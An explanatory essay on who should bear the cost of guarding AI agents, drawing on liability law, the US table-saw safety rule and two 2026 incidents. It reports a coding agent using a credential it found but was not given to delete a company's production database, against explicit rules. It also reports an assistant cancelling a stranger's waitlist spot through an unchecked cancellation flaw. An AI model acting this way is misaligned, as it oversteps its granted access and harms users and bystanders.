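# Who should bear the cost of guarding dangerous AI agent tools, the maker or the user

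## AI agents, their guards, and who can be made to pay

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands or sending messages, to reach a goal. A chatbot only produces text for a person to read, while an agent's model also writes requests to use tools such as a command line, a web browser or a payment service. The surrounding software executes each request and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next request, until the task ends or something stops it. People use agents to write software, answer customers, manage calendars and buy things.

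Most of the useful things an agent could do require a login, so it needs credentials as well as tools. The common form is a token, a string of characters that a program sends with its request instead of a name and password. Anyone who holds a token can use it, and the service receiving the request often cannot tell whether it came from an agent or a person.

An agent with a command line and a powerful access token can delete data, spend money or break into other people's systems. A wrong guess by the model can cause this even without a malicious user. A guard is any feature that prevents or limits the harm. A sandbox isolates the agent from the computer's other files and programs. Network limits restrict which addresses the agent can contact. Narrow credentials give the agent only what its task needs, such as access to a single project or permission to read but not delete. An approval prompt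 holds an action until a person agrees to it. Undo and backups make an action reversible by delaying a deletion or keeping a copy out of the agent's reach.

Containment means guards that limit what an agent can reach or change, whatever the model outputs. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, lists careful isolation as one of the core tenets of securing agents. By contrast, a line in the prompt that forbids destructive commands makes the model less likely to issue one but does not block any that it does issue. A default-on guard is active from the first use unless someone turns it off, while an optional guard protects only the people who find it and switch it on.

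### The parties

The maker is whoever designs and supplies the agent product, often two companies. A model developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, trains the model, and an agent builder wraps it in software that gives it tools and runs it in a loop. The deployer is a business that sets up an agent for its own work or for its customers. The user is the person or firm that gives the agent its task and its access. A bystander is someone the agent harms who did not make, sell or use it.

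These roles overlap, and a single harmful act can involve all of them. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to resolve a customer's complaint and expects a draft reply. The deployer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the application's developer has set it to send without confirmation. If the agent emails out private information, the leak comes from the combination of request, access and design, though the request itself was harmless. Open models, which anyone can download and build on, make the chain of responsibility harder to trace. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a business that builds an agent on an open model hosted in someone else's cloud, and raises the question of who should pay if that agent harms another company.

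The law firm Lander & Rogers lists three parties that could be legally responsible: the developer of the tool, the company that deployed it and the user. Two incidents from 2026 suggest a fourth, the operator of the outside service the agent acts on.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small American company that makes software for car rental businesses to handle reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026 (the date given in the AI Incident Database), it was using Cursor, Anysphere's coding agent, for a routine task in its staging environment, which developers use for testing. Cursor was running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The next day, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described what followed in a long post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

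The agent ran into a credential mismatch, looked for another token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains at Railway, the company that hosted its data, but the token also allowed deletions. The agent used it to send Railway one command, which erased a storage volume containing the live database that the rental businesses depended on and the backups stored with it. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's interface required no confirmation.

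According to Crane, Cursor's built-in prompt and PocketOS's own project rules both forbade destructive commands that nobody had requested. When he asked the agent to explain, it listed the rules it had broken, in what much of the press called a confession. It also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Models generate such explanations after the event, so this one is weak evidence of what led to the command. The command itself is not in dispute, because Railway published it too.

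The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to Farrant's *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (2026). On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. By Monday, April 27, Railway had recovered the missing data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

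Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway. He wrote that Cursor had advertised guardrails against exactly this kind of command. He thought Railway's failures were arguably worse because they were architectural: it allowed deletion without confirmation, kept backups in the same place as the original, and issued tokens that were "effectively root", meaning that each could do anything. He put off the question of how much to blame the model. Some social media users blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. He replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society.

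Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the cause was a "rogue customer AI" holding a token with full permissions (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). He added that the agent had used an old route into the system that lacked Railway's delay on deletions. Abdelwahab, a Railway engineer, gives more detail in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect at once. So Railway had already built the guard that would have saved the database, but had not applied it to the API, which scripts and agents use. It extended the delay to the API within days and gave the incident as the reason in its notes on the change (Railway, 2026).

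Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, including ones tied to a single project and environment, but he conceded that the setup process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. Both may be partly right. Apart from a login method meant for third-party apps, the options Abdelwahab listed limit where a token can be used but not which actions it can perform. PocketOS needed a token that could edit domains but not delete data.

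ABC News asked Cursor's maker and Anthropic for comment and reported no reply from either. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from them.

### The gym waiting list

The other incident was smaller, and there is less evidence for it. On August 10, 2026, Australia's ABC News reported that a man it called Andrew had asked his AI assistant to book his gym classes. The assistant ran on OpenClaw, standalone agent software that connects a model of the user's choice to websites, calendars and payment services. Information Age gave the details. The agent found a way around the gym's booking limits and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could also move him up a waiting list. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, so it tried cancelling the spot of the person in first place. It reported that the cancellation had worked and that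 Andrew had moved from fourth to third. When he asked it to put the other person back, it could not.

In some later reports, the stranger loses a place in the class itself, but the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government's cyber security agency, and Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describe a removal from the waiting list. All of these accounts come from the ABC's report. Many readers doubted Andrew because he works for a company that sells AI products to businesses, so the whole story should be treated as alleged.

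Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the same thing could happen with any agent software, and that the newest models from the leading laboratories would usually refuse. This suggests the problem lies with the model rather than his product. Andrew was reportedly using Anthropic's Claude, though which version is unknown, and the magazine carried no comment from Anthropic or the gym. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of information technology at Australian Catholic University, faulted OpenClaw for giving a model tools and access without strong guardrails. She also faulted the booking system, which reportedly had no check on cancelling other people's bookings. The ASD advised individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and approve their actions, and advised online services to authenticate their users.

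The PocketOS deletion harmed the user, PocketOS, which had chosen the agent, stood to gain from its work and could have kept a recent backup elsewhere. It also harmed PocketOS's rental customers. They count as bystanders because they had no part in using the agent, but each had a contract with PocketOS and could complain to it. The gym incident harmed a bystander who had no such contract. The person at the head of the queue had not chosen the agent, could not have installed a guard against it, and may never have learned why their place disappeared.

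### What a guard costs, and to whom

Disputes about who should pay for guards tend to treat three separate costs as one. One is the cost of building a guard, which includes engineering, testing and upkeep. This can take little work, as it did for Railway, which already had a 48-hour delay and needed only days to extend it.

A guard also makes a tool somewhat less useful, and two guards against the same accident can differ a good deal in how much. An approval prompt requires someone to be at the screen, and a token with narrow permissions can stop a legitimate job halfway. Abdelwahab explains that automated deployment scripts had long relied on an API that acted as soon as it received a valid request. A mandatory "type the name to confirm" would have broken scripts that run unattended at night, whereas a delayed deletion leaves them working.

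The last cost is the harm that remains, since no guard stops everything. A sandbox on Andrew's computer would not have protected the stranger on the waiting list, because the agent needed access to the booking site to do its job. An approval prompt might have helped if Andrew had read it and cared.

The expense of building a guard, the speed lost to it, and the harm it fails to prevent can fall on different people. A maker required to build a guard can recover part of the expense by charging users more. The guard slows users down no matter who wrote it. The victim, who may be a bystander, bears any remaining harm unless the law shifts the loss to someone else.

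### How the law can move the cost

An AI agent owns nothing, so no court can collect damages from it, and a person or company has to pay. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, took this position in September 2026 when he objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Brinsa points out that no rule, statute or court decision yet supports his remarks. In *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, Stan (2026) found no clear answer in the law on who should pay.

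Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The injured party must show what a careful company or person would have done, that the defendant did less, and that the shortfall led to the harm. Strict liability drops the question of care, and a defendant can owe damages after doing everything a careful company would do. In American law, strict liability for products still requires a defect, of which there are three kinds:

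- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own plan in a particular unit, such as a saw that leaves the factory with a cracked blade guard. Software copies are normally identical, so this kind should be rare among agents.
- A design defect is a fault in the plan, which every unit shares. The complaint that a maker left out a guard belongs here, and many courts judge it by weighing the danger against the cost of a safer design, which brings the inquiry back close to negligence.
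- A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger or how to avoid it. Crane's complaint that nothing on Railway's token screen disclosed the power to delete has this form.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and nobody has settled what careful practice is. Anat Lior, an assistant professor of law at Drexel University, thinks the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to carry primary responsibility, with a share for companies that host or deploy a model when their choices contribute to the harm. Neither view puts the loss on the deployer by default, but in Australia the law firm Mallesons advises organizations that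 they will in many cases be liable for what their agents do.

A maker's terms of service can also shift losses to users who accept them, but they cannot bind people who never agreed to them, such as a stranger on a waiting list.

All of these routes open only after someone has suffered harm. Safety regulation applies earlier. A government requires a guard, or bans products without one, and punishes violations even if no accident follows. American regulators spent years on such a rule for table saws before dropping it. The European Union is using both regulation and liability for AI. Its AI Act lets regulators fine companies, and a separate directive that takes effect in December 2026 will, according to Axios, make it easier for people to win compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software.

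The maker could bear the cost of guarding agents by building the guards in and shipping them switched on. Or the user, who knows the task and the data at stake, could choose and pay for as much protection as the work seems to need. The cost could also follow control, with each party paying for the risks it could have limited. In the PocketOS case, Railway would then answer for the instant deletion, PocketOS for the token it left in a file, and Anysphere for an agent that picked up a credential nobody had given it.

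## The table-saw safety rule that the United States proposed and dropped

A table saw has a motor-driven circular blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes wood into it by hand. About 30,000 people a year in the United States go to an emergency room after touching the blade. From 2003 to 2025, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal regulator of household products, considered making every manufacturer build in a guard that has been on sale since 2004, but it never issued the rule. The attempt still helps in judging a similar mandate for AI agents, because CPSC had estimates of how many saws people owned, how often the blades injured someone and what the guard would cost. A saw usually injures the person operating it, so the case is closer to PocketOS losing its own database than to the stranger losing a place on the gym's waiting list.

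### How the guard works

The guard is active injury mitigation (AIM), a system that detects a hand at the saw blade and stops or retracts the blade within milliseconds. The best-known version comes from SawStop, an American company. The saw puts a weak electrical signal on the blade. Dry wood hardly affects the signal, but a human body stores electric charge, so the signal changes as soon as skin touches the blade. The change sets off a cartridge that brakes the blade, and the blade's momentum swings it below the table. The blade stops in under five milliseconds, according to *NCL Blasts FTC for Undermining Table Saw Safety Standards*, a press release from the National Consumers League, an advocacy group that supported the rule.

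The owner then needs a new cartridge, which costs about $95, and a new blade, which costs $30 to $90. SawStop estimated from its cartridge sales that this happens about once every nine years per saw.

CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), the last and fullest version of the proposal, describes two other designs. Bosch's REAXX saw used a small explosive charge to drive the blade down. This left the blade intact, and each cartridge could be used for two activations, but a patent ruling barred the saw from the American market in 2017. The Felder Group's system uses an electric field to sense a hand before it touches the blade, then pulls the blade down by reversing the polarity of two electromagnets. Felder offers it only on its most expensive saw, which can cost more than $25,000.

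Like security software, AIM can raise false alarms. Aluminum and very wet wood conduct electricity well enough to trigger the brake, so saws with AIM have a bypass mode for cutting them. SawStop's saws turn the protection back on at the next start. The equivalent for an agent tool is a guard that is on by default and can be temporarily overridden.

### The 3.5-millimeter test

The proposed rule set a result that every new saw would have to achieve, without naming any of these systems. In the test, a probe representing a finger moves toward the spinning blade at one meter per second, with the blade at its maximum height, and the blade may cut no more than 3.5 millimeters into the probe. At that speed a finger travels one millimeter every millisecond, so the saw has roughly 3.5 milliseconds to detect the contact and get the blade out of the way.

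The limit is based on the depth at which a finger wound changes from simple to complex. UL, which publishes the voluntary safety standard for table saws, had put that depth at 4 millimeters below the surface of the skin. Simple cuts generally heal without complications, often with home care, while deeper ones can reach nerves and arteries. The outer layer of skin is about half a millimeter thick, and the probe represents the flesh beneath it, so CPSC staff subtracted 0.5 from 4 to get 3.5 millimeters.

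Existing saws could already pass the proposed test. CPSC staff used a conductive rubber probe, wired to a circuit that imitates the electrical properties of a human body, and measured cuts of 1.5 to 2.8 millimeters on a SawStop saw and 1.8 to 2.5 on the Bosch. They found that the depth of the cut rises linearly with the speed of the probe, so the choice of one meter per second as the test speed is important. CPSC thought hands moved more slowly than that in most accidents. It cited data from Stephen Gass, a founder of SawStop, that put the likely maximum at 0.368 meters per second, though Gass had an obvious interest in the answer. Hands can move faster during kickback, when the blade catches the wood and throws it back toward the user, sometimes pulling a hand in with it. CPSC accepted that a hand could then exceed the test speed, and that active injury mitigation (AIM) might reduce an amputation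 to a wound needing microsurgery rather than to a scratch.

A harder engineering question was whether small, cheap saws could carry the system. SawStop's 68-pound compact saw passed the test. No battery-powered saw had AIM, so staff bolted a SawStop brake onto a 33-pound model and fired the brake by remote control. The blade stopped, and the saw jumped about an inch but was undamaged. This is decent evidence that a light frame can withstand the shock, but the test saw had added aluminum framing, and the test did not cover hand detection.

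### From petition to withdrawal

Gass, his colleagues David Fanning and James Fulmer, and others petitioned CPSC for a mandatory standard on April 15, 2003. *Table Saw Update 2019* (Pollitzer and Kim, 2019), the cover note and staff briefing for a vote by the commissioners, describes the agency's response. The Commission voted to grant the petition on July 11, 2006, but four days later it lost its quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to act. Staff kept collecting injury data. In October 2011 CPSC published an advance notice, which American agencies use to request information before drafting a rule, and received about 1,600 comments.

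In the spring of 2017, the CPSC voted 3 to 2 to publish a full proposal. *Statement of Commissioner Joseph P. Mohorovic* explains his vote against it but agrees that tens of thousands of people a year were getting hurt and that ordinary blade guards could probably never be fully effective. Of 437 public comments on the proposal, about 66 supported regulation. Most of the others opposed it, many of them from woodworkers who wanted to make the choice themselves.

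CPSC revised the proposal and voted again on October 18, 2023, this time 3 to 1. It published the new version on November 1. CPSC's *Minutes of Commission Meeting* (2023) include statements from commissioners on both sides. Richard Trumka Jr., who voted in favor, wrote that he had stopped using his own table saw after too many close calls, and that the rule could bring the largest net benefits of any in the agency's history. Peter Feldman, who cast the vote against, called the proposal "simply not ready". He objected on competition grounds, because the company that asked for the rule held more than 100 patents on AIM and CPSC did not know on what terms, if any, other makers could use them. Consumer Reports' *CR comments to CPSC on table saws SNPR* (2024) backed the proposal and urged CPSC to finish the rule as soon as feasible.

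On August 20, 2025, with Feldman now acting chairman, the Commission announced that it was dropping the table-saw rule and five other pending rules. CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025) gave general reasons for the whole group: unnecessary costs, less consumer choice, less competition, and unfair advantages for foreign companies. The last reason fits table saws, since the German group TTS had bought SawStop in 2017. The formal notice in the Federal Register (2025) took effect on September 29 and added only that the Commission no longer intended to issue a final rule. To revive the rule, the Commission would have to start with a new proposal. Neither document contains a new estimate of injuries or costs, or responds to the estimates CPSC had published two years earlier.

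The proposed rule allowed any technology that passed the test. In a later list of accomplishments, however, CPSC described the rule as a mandate for one patented technology and said it had "prevented a would-be table saw monopoly." The difference may have been small in practice, because staff had expected in 2019 that most makers would have to license SawStop's patents or stop selling table saws.

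The decision angered consumer groups. In *CPSC Abandons Critical Safety Rulemakings, Leaving Consumers at Risk*, Daniel Greene of the National Consumers League said that the decision came from "politics and cruelty" and not from evidence. He called on Congress to require the safety standards by law.

### Injuries held steady as guards improved

CPSC can impose a standard only if the industry's voluntary standard is not good enough, so the case for the rule depended heavily on how well that standard was working. Saws used to come with a one-piece guard bolted on behind the blade. Some cuts were impossible with it in place, and taking it off also removed the parts that prevent kickback. Since January 2010 the voluntary standard has required a modular blade guard, a removable cover that attaches to a riving knife. The riving knife is a curved plate behind the blade that keeps the two halves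 of the wood from pinching the blade, and it can stay on when the cover comes off.

If the new design prevented many injuries, the national count should have fallen as people replaced their old saws. Using a sample of hospital emergency departments, CPSC estimated 30,100 blade injuries in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021. In between, the count never dropped below 29,500, and it peaked at 34,600 in 2020. Staff found no statistically significant trend in the total, or in amputations, hospital admissions or finger and hand injuries.

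Because the number of saws in use changed over the period, staff also calculated an injury rate. It was 34.7 injuries per 10,000 saws in 2010, 38.1 in 2017 and 29.9 in 2021. The 2021 rate is low partly because the estimated number of saws in use rose by 1.2 million in a single year. The rate shows no significant trend either.

These estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for 2010 runs from 24,000 to 36,200, and those for other years are nearly as wide. A modest improvement might not show up in such data, but a large one probably would. CPSC concluded that the voluntary standard had not reduced injuries, in part because users often remove the modular guard.

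### The arithmetic for one bench saw

Bench saws, the small, portable and relatively cheap type, make up about 79 percent of sales. CPSC's calculation for them starts with the total number of injuries. It added 26,501 emergency-room cases from a special study of 2017 to an estimated 22,675 cases that doctors treated elsewhere, for a total of 49,176. It valued the harm at $3.97 billion a year. Amputations were about 9 percent of the injuries but accounted for 55 percent of that sum.

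Bench saws accounted for about $2.2 billion of the harm, and Americans had about 5.35 million of them in use, which works out to $411 a year per saw. Over a bench saw's life of about ten years, that adds up to $4,110. Economists count future costs at less than present ones, and CPSC's discount rate of 3 percent a year reduces the total to $3,503 in today's money. A guard that prevented every blade injury would therefore be worth that much per bench saw, several times the price of many of the saws.

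On the other side of the ledger, CPSC used a low and a high estimate:

| Cost per bench saw | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building AIM into the saw | $193 | $651 |
| Replacement cartridges and blades over ten years | $118 | $118 |
| Loss to people who no longer buy a saw, spread over the saws still sold | $26 | $462 |
| Total as CPSC gave it | $338 | $1,210 |

The low figure for building the system in comes from SawStop and the high one from the Power Tool Institute, the manufacturers' trade group, both adjusted for inflation. (The high column adds up to $1,231. CPSC lost about $20 between two of its tables, and the low column is a dollar off because of rounding. Neither affects the conclusion.)

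Even at the high estimate, the benefit is almost three times the cost. CPSC multiplied the difference by the number of saws people would still buy each year and did the same for the two larger types of saw. Its main result was a net benefit of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year.

In the same analysis, CPSC assumed that manufacturers would pass the whole cost of a mandatory guard on to buyers. The cheapest bench saws would more than double in price, to $400 or more. Total table-saw sales would fall by 17 percent at the low cost estimate and by about 50 percent, or some 330,000 saws a year, at the high one. Buyers would probably also pay for patent royalties, which CPSC left out because they move money between parties without using up resources. A rule aimed at the maker would therefore have taken the decision away from users and still left them paying most of the cost.

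Some of the people priced out would hire a professional or borrow a saw. Others would keep using an old saw or make the cut with a more dangerous tool. CPSC acknowledged that this would reduce the rule's benefits but did not estimate by how much.

### How well the result holds up

CPSC made one mistake that favored the rule. Its text assumes that AIM would prevent only 90 percent of the injury costs, because some people cut themselves on a blade that isn't running, switch the system off, or hit the blade too fast. That assumption lowers the benefit per bench saw from $3,503 to $3,153. But CPSC used the full $3,503 in the table behind its headline result, and made the same mistake for the other types of saw. Recalculating at 90 percent lowers the total to between $1.11 billion and $2.07 billion a year, which is still well above zero.

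The 90 percent figure is partly a judgment. SawStop reported more than 7,000 activations without a severe injury, which would support a higher figure, but SawStop sells the system. At 70 percent, the net benefit is still about $780 million a year with the high cost estimate. CPSC printed the components of that sum as dollars per saw, such as $272.92 for a bench saw, but they are totals in millions of dollars.

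CPSC also stated that the costs would exceed the benefits if replacement parts cost the $36 a year that the Power Tool Institute claimed. CPSC's own tables don't support this. Over ten years, $36 a year has a present value of about $307, which is $189 more than CPSC had assumed. That difference is far too small to cancel a net benefit of thousands of dollars.

The value placed on pain affects the result more. Medical bills and lost work make up 31 percent of the injury costs. The other 69 percent is pain and suffering, which CPSC valued using jury awards in product liability cases. If the same split holds for bench saws, counting only medical bills and lost work would put the benefit at about $980 per saw, between the low and high cost estimates. It would be odd to leave out pain entirely when valuing a lost finger, but the lower figure shows how much the result depends on a value that no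 market sets.

### The study that could remove most of the benefit

A more serious problem with the $3,503 figure is that it assumes a new saw without AIM would injure people as often as the average saw already in use. In 2017, millions of the saws in use had the old one-piece guard, but the rule would have applied only to new saws, which already come with modular guards under the voluntary standard. If modular guards prevent most injuries, there are far fewer left for AIM to prevent.

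CPSC had trouble finding out which types of saw were involved in injuries. It discarded telephone interviews from 2014 and 2015 because the answers seemed to depend on the interviewer. A study of 2016 cases failed to identify the type of saw in 62 percent of its investigations. CPSC got better results from a special study of 2017 emergency-room cases, which its field staff investigated and in which experts classified the saws by model, weight and photographs.

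Of the estimated 26,500 injuries, 17,800 happened on saws with the old guard and 3,200 on saws with the modular one, although by then 3.9 million of the 6.9 million saws were modular. The study estimated the risk at 60.76 injuries per 10,000 old saws and 8.19 per 10,000 modular ones. CPSC later gave the ratio between the two risks as 7.19. In the briefing that accompanies Pollitzer and Kim, staff noted that an 85 percent lower risk was about what CPSC expected from AIM itself, and that the finding, if true, "would substantially reduce the net benefits" of the rule.

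A rough calculation shows how far. The average saw in the study had 38 injuries per 10,000, so a modular saw had about a fifth of the average risk. Applying that fraction to every type of saw, and keeping CPSC's costs and sales, gives the last row here:

| Assumption | Benefit per bench saw | Net benefit per bench saw | Net benefit per year, all saws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIM prevents all injury costs (CPSC's headline) | $3,503 | $2,293 to $3,165 | $1.28 to $2.32 billion |
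| AIM prevents 90 percent | $3,153 | $1,943 to $2,815 | $1.11 to $2.07 billion |
| AIM prevents 70 percent | $2,452 | $1,242 to $2,114 | $0.78 to $1.56 billion |
| AIM prevents 90 percent, and modular saws have a fifth of the average risk | about $670 | –$540 to $330 | –$0.08 to $0.28 billion |

Under that last assumption, the rule's benefits roughly equal its costs, and for bench saws the costs could easily be higher. CPSC reached a similar view in 2023, writing that if the voluntary standard worked as well as the study suggested, the rule's benefits "would not be strongly negative and could be positive". This is a much weaker claim than that the rule would have the largest net benefits in the agency's history.

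CPSC gave four reasons for not accepting the finding:

- The study covered a single year.
- In about a fifth of the injuries, nobody could tell which guard the saw had been made with.
- People who bought the newer saws may have been more careful to begin with.
- The national injury count had not fallen.

The objection that the data cover only one year is weak on its own, since one year of good data could reveal a sevenfold difference. The unidentified saws matter more. Even if all of them had modular guards, the old saws would still have nearly three times the risk of the new ones, so the unidentified saws cannot explain the whole gap. But in that extreme case the benefit of AIM on a new bench saw would be about $1,770, more than even the high cost estimate, so whether the rule's benefits exceed its costs could depend on which guards those saws had.

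It is plausible that careful buyers explain the result, but this supports the rule less than CPSC implied. If cautious people buy the new saws, those saws will have few accidents whatever guard they carry, and AIM will prevent few injuries while these people remain the main customers. The benefit would grow only as less cautious owners replaced their worn-out saws.

The flat injury count is the strongest of the four reasons. If modular guards cut the risk by a factor of seven, and more than half of all saws had them by 2017, the injury rate should have dropped by nearly half. A drop that large would almost certainly show in the hospital data, despite their wide margins of error, but the estimated rate rose slightly. Five consumer groups made the same point in Consumer Reports' *Joint comments to CPSC on staff report regarding table saw safety*, writing that the finding "defies common sense".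 The Power Tool Institute instead thought the study confirmed that the voluntary standard was working and, if anything, understated how well.

A smaller effect would fit the flat count better, and the rule would still be justified. On CPSC's figures, the costs of AIM on bench saws would exceed its benefits at the high cost estimate only if modular guards cut the risk by almost four fifths. A reduction that large should have lowered the overall rate by more than 40 percent by 2017. So the rule's benefits would probably have exceeded its costs, though likely by less than CPSC claimed.

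Both sets of data could be right if people spent many more hours at each saw in 2017 than in 2010, because the extra use could have offset the safer saws and kept the number of injuries steady. Staff noticed this gap in 2019 and recommended a survey of how people use their saws and a second study of injuries, to provide information that they thought CPSC would need "to advance any rulemaking". Four years later, CPSC proposed the rule again with three more years of hospital data, but acknowledged that its trend analysis did not consider changes in how people used their saws.

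## The case for making the maker pay

CPSC spent 22 years on a guard for one kind of saw and still did not know for certain whether the guard was worth its price. Supporters of maker liability think it can settle such questions without a regulator. A company that owes damages when its product hurts someone will compare the price of a guard with the damages it expects to pay, and it usually has better figures than a government agency can collect.

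Users would still pay much of the cost, as they would have under the saw rule, because a company that expects to pay damages will try to recover them through its prices. The main effect of liability is to give the maker a reason to build the guard.

### The cheapest cost avoider

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar who later became a federal judge, set out the central idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He thought accident law should minimize the sum of the harm from accidents and the expense of preventing them. The law should therefore put the loss on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could prevent the accident at the lowest cost, even if that party did nothing wrong. If prevention would cost more than the accidents, that party may choose to pay for the accidents instead, which is a good result by Calabresi's standard.

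Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hosting company has 100,000 customers whose agents can delete data. Each year one customer in 1,000 loses $20,000 this way, for a total of 100 accidents and $2 million in losses, or an average of $20 per customer. The company could prevent nine in ten of these accidents by delaying every deletion, at a cost of $500,000 a year, or $5 per customer. A customer who had to build the same protection alone would pay $50 a year.

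If customers bear the losses, they have no reason to act, because each would have to spend $50 on protection to save an average of only $18. The company will spend $500,000 to save $1.8 million if it has to bear the losses itself.

Makers often hear about accidents from all their customers, while a single user may see one or none. They can also fix a design once for everyone, as Railway did when it extended its deletion delay to the API.

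The maker can also spread whatever loss remains. In the example, the delay still lets through ten accidents a year, which cost $200,000 in total. If the company pays for them and raises its prices to match, each customer pays $2 more and nobody loses $20,000. Calabresi counted loss spreading as a benefit in its own right, since a loss that would close one small firm does little damage when thousands of people share it. American courts have taken up the idea. In *Cepeda v. Cumberland Engineering Company, Inc.* (1978), the New Jersey Supreme Court listed seven factors for judging a product's design, including whether the maker could spread the loss through its prices or insurance.

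The user is sometimes the cheapest cost avoider. Only PocketOS, for example, could have known that it had left a powerful token in an unrelated file. Calabresi's rule puts the cost on the maker only where the maker's guard is cheaper than the user's.

### Buyers who cannot see the risk, and bystanders who never agreed to it

If the hosting company's customers knew the risk, nobody would need to sue. Customers would pay up to $18 a year more for a service with the delay, and the company could provide it for $5. But suppose they believe only one customer in 100,000 has such an accident. The delay is worth 18 cents to each of them, and no company will spend $500,000 to earn $18,000. A rival that leaves out the delay can charge less and take the business.

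Users of agents could easily make this mistake. Serious failures are rare for any one user, and a user who watches an agent work well for weeks learns nothing about what a token would let it delete. Roger Traynor, a California judge, cited the same problem in the mid-20th century to justify strict liability for mass-produced goods, whose manufacture he called "beyond the ken of the general public".

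Contracts don't solve the problem either, because few customers study the clause disclaiming the maker's responsibility. A maker that offered a more generous clause would take on the cost and win little extra business.

Bystanders have no contract. If the accidents in the example hurt outsiders, even perfectly informed customers would have no selfish reason to pay for the delay. Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on people outside the deal that produced it. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) contrasts a driver who chooses to use an autonomous vehicle with a hospital patient who doesn't know AI is involved in their care. Only the driver has any control over whether to accept the risk.

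American courts once generally let people sue a manufacturer only if they had a contract with it. *MacPherson v. Buick*, a 1916 New York decision, ended that limit for carelessly made cars. The change allowed injured pedestrians as well as drivers to sue the carmaker, according to *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024).

The externality alone doesn't prove that the maker should pay, since a court could make the user pay instead. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) argues that the law should treat an agent as acting for the person or organization that deploys it, much as an employee acts for an employer. To justify making the maker pay, one must also show either that the maker can prevent the harm more cheaply or that the user can't pay for it.

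### The punch press without a guard

The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Bexiga v. Havir Mfg. Corp.* (1972) concerned a maker that expected its customers to fit the guard. In June 1966, John Bexiga Jr. was 18, still in high school, and working nights at the Regina Corporation's plant in Rahway, New Jersey. One evening a foreman moved him to a 10-ton punch press he had never used, showed him how it worked and left him alone. He had to lay a metal disc on the die, take his hand away and press a foot pedal, which brought down a ram that punched two holes in the disc. He had done this about 270 times in 40 minutes when he noticed a disc out of place and reached back to fix it just as his foot went to the pedal. The ram crushed his right hand, and he lost fingers.

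Havir Manufacturing had built the press in 1961 and sold it to Regina through a dealer. The press had a guard over the flywheel but none around the ram. A mechanical engineer who testified for the Bexiga family called it a "booby trap". He described two guards that the industry already knew about when Havir sold the press. One was a pair of starting buttons placed so that the operator had to keep both hands on them and away from the ram. The other was a gate that kept hands out.

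Havir argued that, by trade custom, makers sold presses like this one without guards and buyers added guards to suit their work. The engineer agreed that this was the custom but said that buyers "almost never" added them. He also conceded that a gate would get in the way of some jobs, such as punching a four-foot pipe. But the two-button control suited every normal use of the press, and makers generally fitted it to their larger presses, which he considered no more dangerous than this one.

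The trial judge dismissed the case after hearing only the family's side, and an appeals court agreed. It said Havir had no reason to expect Regina to use the press without adding guards, especially since state law required factory owners to install them.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision and ordered a new trial. It held that a maker can't rely on the buyer to install a guard if the product is finished and usable, is unreasonably dangerous without the guard, and could feasibly have left the factory with it. Casebriefs' *Bexiga v. Havir Mfg. Corp*, a summary for law students, quotes the court as unwilling to leave safety to the "haphazard conduct of the ultimate purchaser". The court reasoned that if the public interest required guards on all presses, the only way to be certain of getting them was to make the manufacturer fit them.

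The court also refused to let Havir blame Bexiga for putting his hand under the ram. A guard was supposed to prevent that slip, so it made no sense to require one and then excuse the maker when the slip happened.

On the same day, the court decided *Finnegan v. Havir Mfg. Corp* (1972), a suit by a man who had injured his hand in a punch press at a different company. Each employer might have thought its accident was a freak event, but Havir was the defendant in both cases and could see that the accidents formed a pattern.

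*Bexiga* is a good precedent for default-on guards because the court looked at what buyers actually did. Guards were available and the law required factory owners to use them, but most presses apparently had none. Today, CPSC similarly advises designers to remove a hazard if possible, guard against it if not, and rely on a warning only as a last resort.

A company that supplies only a part of the product has a better defense. In *Zaza v. Marquess & Nell*, a later decision of the same court (Justia, 1996), hot water and carbon overflowed from a tank at a Maxwell House coffee plant and burned a worker over a fifth of his body. The plans called for three safety devices, but Maxwell House had apparently chosen to leave them out. A 15-employee family firm had built the tank to order for $7,400, with holes for the devices. The court found that the firm owed the worker nothing, because the specifications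 it followed were not obviously dangerous and it could not have fitted the devices in its own workshop.

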